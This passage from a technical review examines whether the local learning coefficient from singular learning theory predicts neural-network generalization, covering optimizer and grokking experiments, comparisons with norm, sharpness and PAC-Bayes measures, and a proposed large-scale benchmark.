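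Lau and colleagues also trained networks with an explicit penalty α‖w‖², for α between 0 and 0.1, and again found lower λ̂ under stronger regularization. Part of that drop may come from the slope that the penalty leaves in the loss used for sampling.

In each series, changing one training setting changes both λ̂ and test accuracy. These results don't establish that the lower λ̂ caused the higher accuracy, because the setting also changes other properties of the solution, such as its sharpness and weight norm. A causal test would have to change λ̂ while holding those properties fixed.

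### Changing the optimizer

Entropy-SGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues designed to find wide valleys of the loss, comes closer to changing λ̂ directly. It minimizes the local free energy with a Gaussian pull, and Lau and colleagues derived their estimator from the same quantity. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST, 80 times with Entropy-SGD and 80 times with ordinary SGD. The estimates were all on the order of 1,000, and they were lower for Entropy-SGD, as predicted. This is a reasonable check that λ̂ responds when an optimizer targets what λ̂ is meant to measure, but it doesn't show that low λ̂ improves accuracy.

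The values themselves are doubtful. In their hackathon report *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) say that the sampler failed to converge on this network. The published settings support this claim, because with γ = 100 and 400 steps of size 10⁻⁵, the variance of the samples in a flat direction reaches only about a third of its final value.

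Saghir and colleagues compared SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. This shortens steps in directions where the model's distribution changes quickly and lengthens them where it hardly changes. To damp the Fisher matrix, they added a small multiple κ of the identity before inverting it. On MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images, natural gradient descent gave a higher λ̂ than SGD across a range of network sizes. Increasing κ, which makes the method more like SGD, lowered λ̂.

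In another experiment they trained a network with SGD until its λ̂ had settled, then made two copies and continued training one with SGD and the other with natural gradient descent. λ̂ often rose in the second copy. When it hardly rose, a higher learning rate made it rise faster and level off at a higher value. In ResNet18, higher learning rates went with lower λ̂ instead, so the effect of the learning rate on λ̂ depends on the optimizer.

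Saghir and colleagues argue that natural gradient descent steers away from degenerate minima rather than merely taking larger steps. As a control, they raised the learning rate of SGD a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and λ̂ did not rise. But this control may be too weak, because natural gradient descent can enlarge steps along flat directions much more, for example by a factor of 100,000 when κ = 0.00001.

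The Hessian trace, a measure of sharpness, was also higher under natural gradient descent, so it ranked the two optimizers in the same order as λ̂. But λ̂ levelled off during training while the trace kept falling.

### Formulas for a network that learns to add

Sometimes a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then becomes accurate on those too. This delayed jump is called grokking. It lets researchers compare solutions in the same architecture that fit the training data about equally well but generalize very differently.

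The usual task is modular addition, in which the network is trained to output the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. For p = 53 there are 2,809 pairs (a, b), and Cullen and colleagues used 40 per cent of them for training. Their network has 2p inputs, which encode a and b, and p outputs, one for each possible answer. It has K hidden units, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs, and 3pK weights in total.

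They derive the LLC by counting the directions that change the function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t² changes nothing, so each unit contributes 3p − 1 directions instead of 3p. If the directions of different units are independent, and K is not too large, the LLC is half their total:

λ = ½ K (3p − 1)

Cullen and colleagues use this formula for the solution that generalizes. For the solution that memorizes, they assume that training has hardly moved the hidden weights and has fitted only the output weights to the data. Treating the hidden weights as frozen gives an LLC between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

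They explain grokking as a move during training from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. The formulas give the opposite order. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing solution has an LLC between 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalizing one has an LLC of 80,896. However, the two formulas describe different models, one with frozen hidden weights and one with all weights free, so comparing them doesn't show which solution is more degenerate in the full network.

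Cullen and colleagues note that the LLC would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units. By their formula, a generalizing solution that used 35 units or fewer would have an LLC below the whole range for memorizing solutions. But in their experiments, the final λ̂ grew in proportion to the width K even though networks of every width generalized, which is evidence against a solution of fixed size.

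The formula also assumes that the inputs vary enough to determine the quadratic function, but in modular addition they don't. There are only p² possible inputs with p outputs each, so at a perfect fit the Hessian has rank at most p³, or 148,877 for p = 53. The formula is half of a rank that would have to be 161,792 for this network, which exceeds that limit.

Cullen and colleagues measured λ̂ for trained networks and found that it rose linearly with both p and K, as predicted. Half the parameter count, 3pK/2, is also linear in both and differs from the formula by 0.6 per cent for this network. These linear trends therefore can't distinguish the LLC from a count of the weights. The size of λ̂ can't either, because Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30 and interpret λ̂ only up to an unknown scale.

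Panickssery and Vaintrob made a different prediction for modular addition. In their theory, the simplest generalizing solution has an effective dimension (2λ) of 4p, whatever the network's width. Their estimates rose almost exactly linearly with p, but at about twice the predicted slope, and were only slightly higher for larger networks. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, Cullen's formula gives an effective dimension of 161,792, while theirs gives 212. The two groups used different networks and sampler settings, but each reports that its measurements support its own theory.

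Panickssery and Vaintrob replaced addition with a random operation, which a network can only memorize. λ̂ then grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, it was close to the number of training examples plus a constant. The fit was worse for larger p, possibly because the networks were too small. At p = 25 there are 500 training examples, whereas the linear law for addition gives a λ̂ of about 200. This is the clearest evidence that memorizing gives a higher λ̂ than generalizing within one architecture, but it compares solutions to two different tasks.

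### Before, during and after the jump

Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ̂ during training, using 100 seeds. It peaked while validation accuracy (accuracy on pairs held out of training) was still low, fell as validation accuracy climbed, and then levelled off. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall. The sampler used only training data, yet λ̂ showed a change that was not obvious from the training loss or training accuracy.

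The Hessian trace showed the same peak and fall, so λ̂ added little to a sharpness measure up to the end of the jump. Afterwards the trace rose while λ̂ continued to fall. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as the network using fewer directions that are each more sharply curved. If so, MacKay's count could also fall while the trace rises. With γ = 5 and nβ = 30, the scale γ/(nβ) is about 0.17. Replacing ten directions of curvature 1 with two of curvature 10 doubles the trace, but lowers half of MacKay's count from 4.3 to 1.0. The divergence therefore shows that λ̂ differs from the trace, but not that it contains information missing from the full Hessian spectrum.

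Cullen and colleagues then varied the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking by the average gap between training and validation accuracy, counting only runs that ended with at least 95 per cent validation accuracy. Higher learning rates went with less severe grokking and a lower peak in λ̂. This agrees with the ResNet18 results and has the same limitation, which is that the learning rate may affect the delay and the peak separately. Cullen and colleagues describe the connection as interpretive.

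Panickssery and Vaintrob also found that λ̂ followed the test loss during training. To stabilize the sampler away from a minimum, they confined it to directions perpendicular to the initial gradient. They warn that these estimates depend strongly on the settings. A reader commenting on *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* questioned whether the λ̂ curve marks the start of generalization. λ̂ rose more steeply around that time, but the falling training loss could explain the rise.

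Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether λ̂ can predict how long the jump takes. The study trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, estimated the LLC before and after the jump in the 168 that grokked, and used these estimates to calculate the change in free energy. Lakkapragada hypothesised, by analogy with chemistry, that the waiting time depends exponentially on this change. The logarithm of the waiting time followed a linear trend against the change, but with a low R². In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada leaves measuring the equivalent barrier in networks to future work.

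A second test used 60 very small networks that pass through several abrupt changes in training. The slope had the opposite sign, and it changed sign again with a different method of detecting those abrupt changes. Lakkapragada calls this test inconclusive.

### Where the ordering fails

Lakkapragada also fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points. A polynomial model is regular, so its LLC is half the number of coefficients, but λ̂ was lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points, so Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited interval can't be right.

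A better explanation is that the estimator gives less weight to directions of small curvature. With 500 examples, γ = 1 and the usual β, the relevant scale γ/(nβ) is about 0.012. For a cubic with four coefficients, the noiseless λ̂ is then about 1.7 for inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and 1.1 for inputs uniform on [−0.5, 0.5], although the LLC is 2 in both cases. Rescaling the inputs can thus lower λ̂ without making the model simpler. Above degree 499, there are also more coefficients than data points, so the training loss has exactly flat directions.

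In another of Lakkapragada's experiments, a model that memorized the data had a lower λ̂ than one that generalized, the reverse of the expected order. The task was to fit a sinusoidal function. The memorizing model was a wide ReLU network, and the generalizing model was a linear regression on sines and cosines. Lakkapragada mentions this result only in a footnote, without numbers, and attributes it to the wide network's many degeneracies.

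Cullen's networks of different widths all learned to generalize, but their λ̂ grew in proportion to their width. A difference in λ̂ between two architectures therefore doesn't indicate which will do better on new data, even when both learn the same task.

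## Predicting generalization: comparison with norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes

λ̂ is a poor guide to which of two architectures will do better on new data, but it might still rank networks of the same architecture. The main reason to expect this is a theorem that connects the learning coefficient to the error of Bayesian prediction.

### The Bayesian result and its limits

Bayesian prediction doesn't choose one network. It averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by their posterior probability. The probability that this average gives to example n + 1 is the ratio of two of the integrals that define the free energy, so the loss on that example is F_{n+1} − F_n. If the model can represent the truth, F_n is on average nS + λ log n plus smaller terms, where S is the entropy of the data. The expected loss on a new example is therefore

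S + λ (log(n + 1) − log n) ≈ S + λ/n

No model can have an expected loss below S, the entropy of the true distribution, so the generalization error is the remaining term, λ/n. For example, a deep linear network with 100 weight matrices of size 100×100 has a million weights, but its learning coefficient λ is 2,525 when the true function is zero. With a million examples, its Bayesian generalization error is about 0.0025, while the formula for regular models, d/(2n), would give 0.5.

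This advantage depends on the averaging. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with mean w³ and variance 1, and the true mean is 0. The excess loss is w⁶/2, so the learning coefficient is 1/6 and the Bayesian error is about 1/(6n). The single best-fitting w sets w³ equal to the sample average, which has variance 1/n, so its expected error is 1/(2n), three times as large. Replacing w³ with w in the model raises the learning coefficient to 1/2 but leaves the error of the best fit unchanged.

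Gradient descent finds a single point and does not sample from the posterior. The theorem concerns the whole-model coefficient at large n, not the LLC of the solution that training reached. Lau and colleagues consider the evidence for the learning coefficient in the Bayesian setting much stronger than the evidence for flatness measures, but they write that beyond that setting, "whether the connection with generalization will continue to hold is unknown".

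Another difficulty is that the predicted effect is small. A Bayesian learner confined to a small ball around w* would have an expected loss of about L(w*) + λ(w*)/n. With 50,000 training images, lowering the LLC by 100 would lower this loss by only 0.002. If two networks had the same L(w*), their LLCs would have to differ by 5,000 to produce a difference of 0.1 in test loss. If λ̂ does predict how well trained networks generalize, this formula probably doesn't explain why.

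### Norms and margins

Other measures of generalization are based on the size of the weights. The simplest is the parameter norm ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. Researchers also use the distance between the trained weights and their initial values, and the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up these products and takes the square root.

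The network abx has parameter norm 1.4 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 10 at (10, 0.1), but its path norm, |ab|, is 1 at both points. The path norm and the product of spectral norms are therefore unchanged by the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against sharpness.

In a classifier, the margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the margin and the product of spectral norms by 10 without changing the predicted class, so many bounds divide a norm by the margin. These measures use the data only through the margin, and they don't depend on how the loss changes around the solution, which is all that the LLC measures.

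### The two terms of a PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a random network. One chooses a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and then any distribution Q afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The usual choice for Q is a Gaussian around the trained weights w with variance σ² in every direction. If P is a Gaussian of the same width around a reference point w₀, then

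KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

The average training error under Q is the error at w plus the expected sharpness, which is the average rise in error under the noise. The bound thus depends on expected sharpness and on the distance from the prior. For example, with 50,000 examples and w at distance 20 from w₀, the square-root term is about 0.45 when σ = 0.1 and about 0.22 when σ = 0.2. A flat solution tolerates more noise and so has a smaller bound. A solution far from w₀ must also tolerate large noise to keep the bound below 1, since an error bound of 1 or more gives no information.

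*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses this to argue that sharpness alone can't explain generalization, since it controls only one of the two terms. In its experiments, larger networks had higher sharpness when trained on random labels than on true ones, as expected. But smaller networks had lower sharpness when trained on random labels, even though networks trained that way can't generalize. Combining sharpness with a norm explained many of the observations.

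### The same trace but different LLCs

Expected sharpness is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. Let ν be the noise added to the weights at a minimum with Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ. The loss rises by ½ Σ hᵢνᵢ², and the average of νᵢ² is σ², so

expected sharpness ≈ ½σ² Σ hᵢ = ½σ² tr(H)

The estimator λ̂ has the same form, multiplied by nβ, but its noise is smaller along steep directions. Each steep direction therefore adds about ½ whatever its curvature, whereas with equal noise in every direction it would add an amount proportional to its curvature.

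For example, two minima of exactly quadratic losses in four parameters could have Hessian eigenvalues (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Measure | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 4 | 4 |
| Expected sharpness, σ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Worst-case sharpness, radius 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| LLC | ½ | 2 |
| λ̂, nβ = 4,600, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| λ̂, nβ = 30, γ = 300 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

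Expected sharpness is the same at both minima. At the minimum with one steep direction, worst-case sharpness is four times as large as at the other, and the LLC is a quarter as large. (If the loss rose as a fourth power along the three flat directions, the LLC there would be 1¼ instead of ½.) The last row uses the sampler settings from the Pythia experiments, where λ̂ is nearly the same at both minima because γ is large compared with every nβhᵢ. In that limit the sampling noise has variance 1/γ in every direction, and λ̂ is nβ times the expected sharpness.

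λ̂ is related to PAC-Bayes flatness measures in a precise way. Let P be a Gaussian around w* with variance 1/γ. The distribution sampled to estimate λ̂ is the Q that minimizes nβ times the average training loss under Q plus KL(Q‖P). A PAC-Bayes bound similarly favours a Q that balances training loss against KL(Q‖P). But the bound does not apply here, because P depends on w* and therefore on the training data. Centring P on w* also removes the distance term, so λ̂ does not depend directly on how far training moved the weights.

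### Ranking thousands of networks

These measures disagree, so only experiments can show which of them predicts generalization. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional image classifiers. They varied seven training settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) with three values each, which gives 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment five times and also used a second data set, of house numbers. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, because otherwise the training loss would predict much of the difference in generalization between networks.

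They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation τ, which compares networks in pairs. A pair agrees with the measure if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalization gap, which is its test error minus its training error. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a useless one and −1 for a reversed one.

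A measure can have a high τ just because it tracks one setting that matters a lot. For example, a hypothetical measure that reflects a network's depth and is otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute a granulated score, Ψ. For each of the seven settings, they compute τ among the three networks that differ only in that setting and average over all choices of the other six. Ψ is the mean of these seven averages. The hypothetical depth measure has a Ψ of only 0.11.

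| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
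| True gap plus noise of standard deviation 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best measure is the inverse of the largest perturbation, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error below about 10 per cent. Its Ψ of 0.516 means that it correctly ranked about 76 per cent of the pairs that differed in only one setting, slightly more than the true gap with a little noise added did. It correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings, though only weakly for dropout (0.148). Several norms correlated negatively with the gap, and they grew with dropout although dropout usually narrows the gap.

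Two results are hard to reconcile with PAC-Bayes theory. The worst-case bound ranked the networks better than the PAC-Bayes bound, even though it is looser. Removing the norm from these bounds also made no significant difference, although the argument from the two terms implies that the norm is needed.

Even a high Ψ may only reflect a common cause. For example, a higher learning rate might lower both a measure and the generalization gap without the measure affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues test for this by calculating how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two training settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best measure scored 0.054 and a noisy version of the true gap scored 0.164. They also warn against drawing conclusions from experiments that change only one or two settings. The ResNet18 results for λ̂ come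 from such experiments.

### Averages and fragility

A measure's average score can hide complete failure under some training conditions. A Ψ of 0.516 could come from ranking about a quarter of the pairs wrongly under every condition, or from ranking every pair correctly under three quarters of the conditions and every pair wrongly under the rest. In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues argued that measures should be robust under each change of conditions. They examined the whole distribution of the sign error (the share of pairs that a measure ranks wrongly) over the conditions, not just its mean.

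Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, applied this test to more than 40 measures and over 10,000 training configurations. They also measured the gap on images from a different distribution, such as corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Sharpness measures were the most consistent in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and their correlation with the gap was often stronger on the out-of-distribution images. The correlations for norm and margin measures often had the wrong sign. When only the learning rate varied, most measures had a substantial sign error. When they fine-tuned pre-trained networks on other image collections, the correlation for sharpness reversed sign. They conclude that no measure is reliable everywhere.

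Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the measures' values as well as their rankings. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on training sets of different sizes and computed the path norm. With SGD and momentum, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error hardly differed between the three settings.

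A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimizer but had almost the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although their test errors were very different. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set ranked the three data sets correctly. This probability is closely related to the free energy of the whole model. Zhang and Louis's estimate of it ignores the training procedure, so it can't distinguish two networks trained differently on the same data.

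λ̂ may be fragile too. In a network with normalization layers, multiplying the weights of a normalized layer by c often leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature along those weights by c². Suppose there are 50,000 examples, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. A direction with curvature 0.01 adds 0.49 to λ̂. If the weights are 100 times as large, its curvature is 0.000001 and it adds 0.002. The theoretical LLC is the same in both cases. Zhang and Louis prove that certain training schedules with a growing learning rate produce exactly this kind of growth in the weights while computing the same predictions at every step. A fixed γ would make λ̂ fall along such a run.

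### Sharpness and complexity in pairs

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, revisit the idea that sharpness must be combined with another measure to explain generalization. They suspect that Jiang and colleagues found little benefit from the norm because their formula for combining it with sharpness was fixed. Cheng and colleagues instead keep separate sharpness and complexity values for each network. If one network has lower values of both than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap. Chance would give a rate of 50 per cent.

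They combined four sharpness measures with four complexity measures to make sixteen pairs. The sharpness measures were the trace and the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian scaled by the size of each weight, and versions of both that actually perturb each weight by up to about half its size. The complexity measures were the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms, and a "function norm" calculated from the network's outputs on reference data.

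The size of the perturbation mattered most. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, the Hessian trace and the parameter norm had a contradiction rate of 49.5 per cent. Replacing the Hessian trace with large perturbations lowered the rate to 3.4 per cent. The function norm was the most reliable norm to combine with sharpness. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, perturbation-based sharpness had a contradiction rate of 2.1 per cent with the function norm and 29.9 per cent with the parameter norm. But for a WideResNet without batch normalization on CIFAR-100, the rate with the function norm was 31.3 per cent, and no pair of measures did well.

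Contradiction rates make a measure look better than Kendall's τ does, because they leave out every pair of networks on which sharpness and complexity disagree. This has little effect on the comparison between perturbation sizes, which is directly relevant to the LLC. The theoretical LLC describes the limit of very small tolerances, and here the infinitesimal versions of sharpness often failed where large perturbations worked. λ̂ uses perturbations of finite size, so its predictive power may depend heavily on β and γ, and could be highest at settings where it estimates the theoretical LLC poorly.

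### Relatives of the LLC in these comparisons

No published large comparison of generalization measures appears to include the LLC. Jiang and colleagues ran their comparison four years before Lau, Murfet and Wei proposed the estimator, and none of the sixteen pairs in the 2026 study uses it. Comparisons have included a few closely related measures.

Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, trained 2,916 ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated Kendall's correlation between several measures and the generalization gap. Effective dimensionality, or MacKay's count, which is twice λ̂ on a quadratic loss, had an overall correlation of 0.326, compared with 0.538 for the Hessian trace. The training loss averaged over Gaussian noise in the weights had the highest correlation, 0.606. All the networks had a training loss near 0.01, so this average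 ranks them almost exactly as expected sharpness does.

| Setting varied | Loss under Gaussian noise | Hessian trace | MacKay's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.342 |
| Momentum | 0.990 | 0.938 | 0.352 |
| Learning rate | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.145 |
| Width | −0.762 | 0.158 | 0.080 |

This is some evidence against λ̂ as a predictor, but it isn't decisive, because MacKay's count depends on the scale α and leaves out directions without curvature. Sharpness also failed when the width varied, and λ̂ may well fail in the same way, since it grew with width in the grokking experiments.

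Bisla and colleagues also tested the gradient of the local entropy, which Entropy-SGD uses during training. It had the lowest overall correlation. Computing it requires samples from a distribution like the one used to compute λ̂. But the gradient measures how far the average of the samples lies from the solution, while λ̂ measures how much the loss rises, so the poor result is weak evidence about the LLC.

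The benchmark by Nakai and colleagues includes several information criteria, which estimate a model's loss on new data by adding a penalty to its training loss. Two of them are related to the LLC. Watanabe's WAIC estimates the Bayesian error from how much the loss on each example varies over the posterior. Takeuchi's criterion uses the penalty tr(H⁻¹C)/n, where C describes how much the gradient varies between examples. When the model matches the truth, C equals H. If H is then inverted only along the directions with non-zero eigenvalues, the trace is the number of those eigenvalues. For the two minima with four parameters, this number is 1 and 4, twice the LLC in both cases. On ordinary test images, information criteria had only small correlations with the gap, some of them negative. On the changed images, most of the correlations were positive. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization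 Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) studies Takeuchi's criterion for networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, and also treats norms alone as insufficient.

The direct evidence for λ̂ comes from much smaller studies, such as the ResNet18 and grokking experiments. Cullen and colleagues found that the link between λ̂ and grokking held across several data sets, widths, weight decays and learning rates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers match changes in λ̂ to known events after training. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict such an event.

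### The missing test and its cost

The missing test would add λ̂ to a comparison like that of Jiang and colleagues and report its Ψ and sign errors for each training setting. It would also have to address several problems specific to λ̂.

Stopping training at a cross-entropy of 0.01 makes the networks comparable, but they have not yet reached a minimum. If a network's loss could fall by another 0.005 nearby, its λ̂ would be about 23 too low with 50,000 examples and β = 1/log n. Researchers could therefore also calculate λ̂ using the divergence from the trained network's own outputs instead of the loss.

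Researchers would also need to use the same sampler settings for all networks and choose them before looking at the test errors. Otherwise they could search for the γ that gives the best ranking. Since λ̂ turns into expected sharpness when γ is large, a good score at one setting might only repeat what is already known about sharpness. The test should therefore include expected sharpness with σ² = 1/γ, and MacKay's count with α = γ/(nβ), for the same networks. λ̂ would need to predict generalization better than both to show that the higher-order shape of the loss helps. Researchers should also report how many sampling runs diverged in each group of networks.

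Such a test is feasible for small image classifiers. The comparison by Bisla and colleagues took about 9,000 GPU hours, or roughly three hours per network. Computing λ̂ for ResNet18 with 3,000 steps and batches of 2,048 images means processing about 6 million images, or 123 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. If a GPU needs 15 seconds per pass, this takes about half an hour. For 2,916 networks, the total is about 1,500 GPU hours for one choice of β and γ. Six choices would take about 9,000 GPU hours, roughly doubling the compute of the original comparison. Adding the local volume of Scherlis and Belrose, which needs few samples, would take little extra compute.

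A comparison for language models would have to use models much smaller than the largest one Urdshals and colleagues studied. Each estimate for that model took them 3.5 hours, so 3,000 estimates would take about 10,500 GPU hours, and training 3,000 models of that size would take far more compute.
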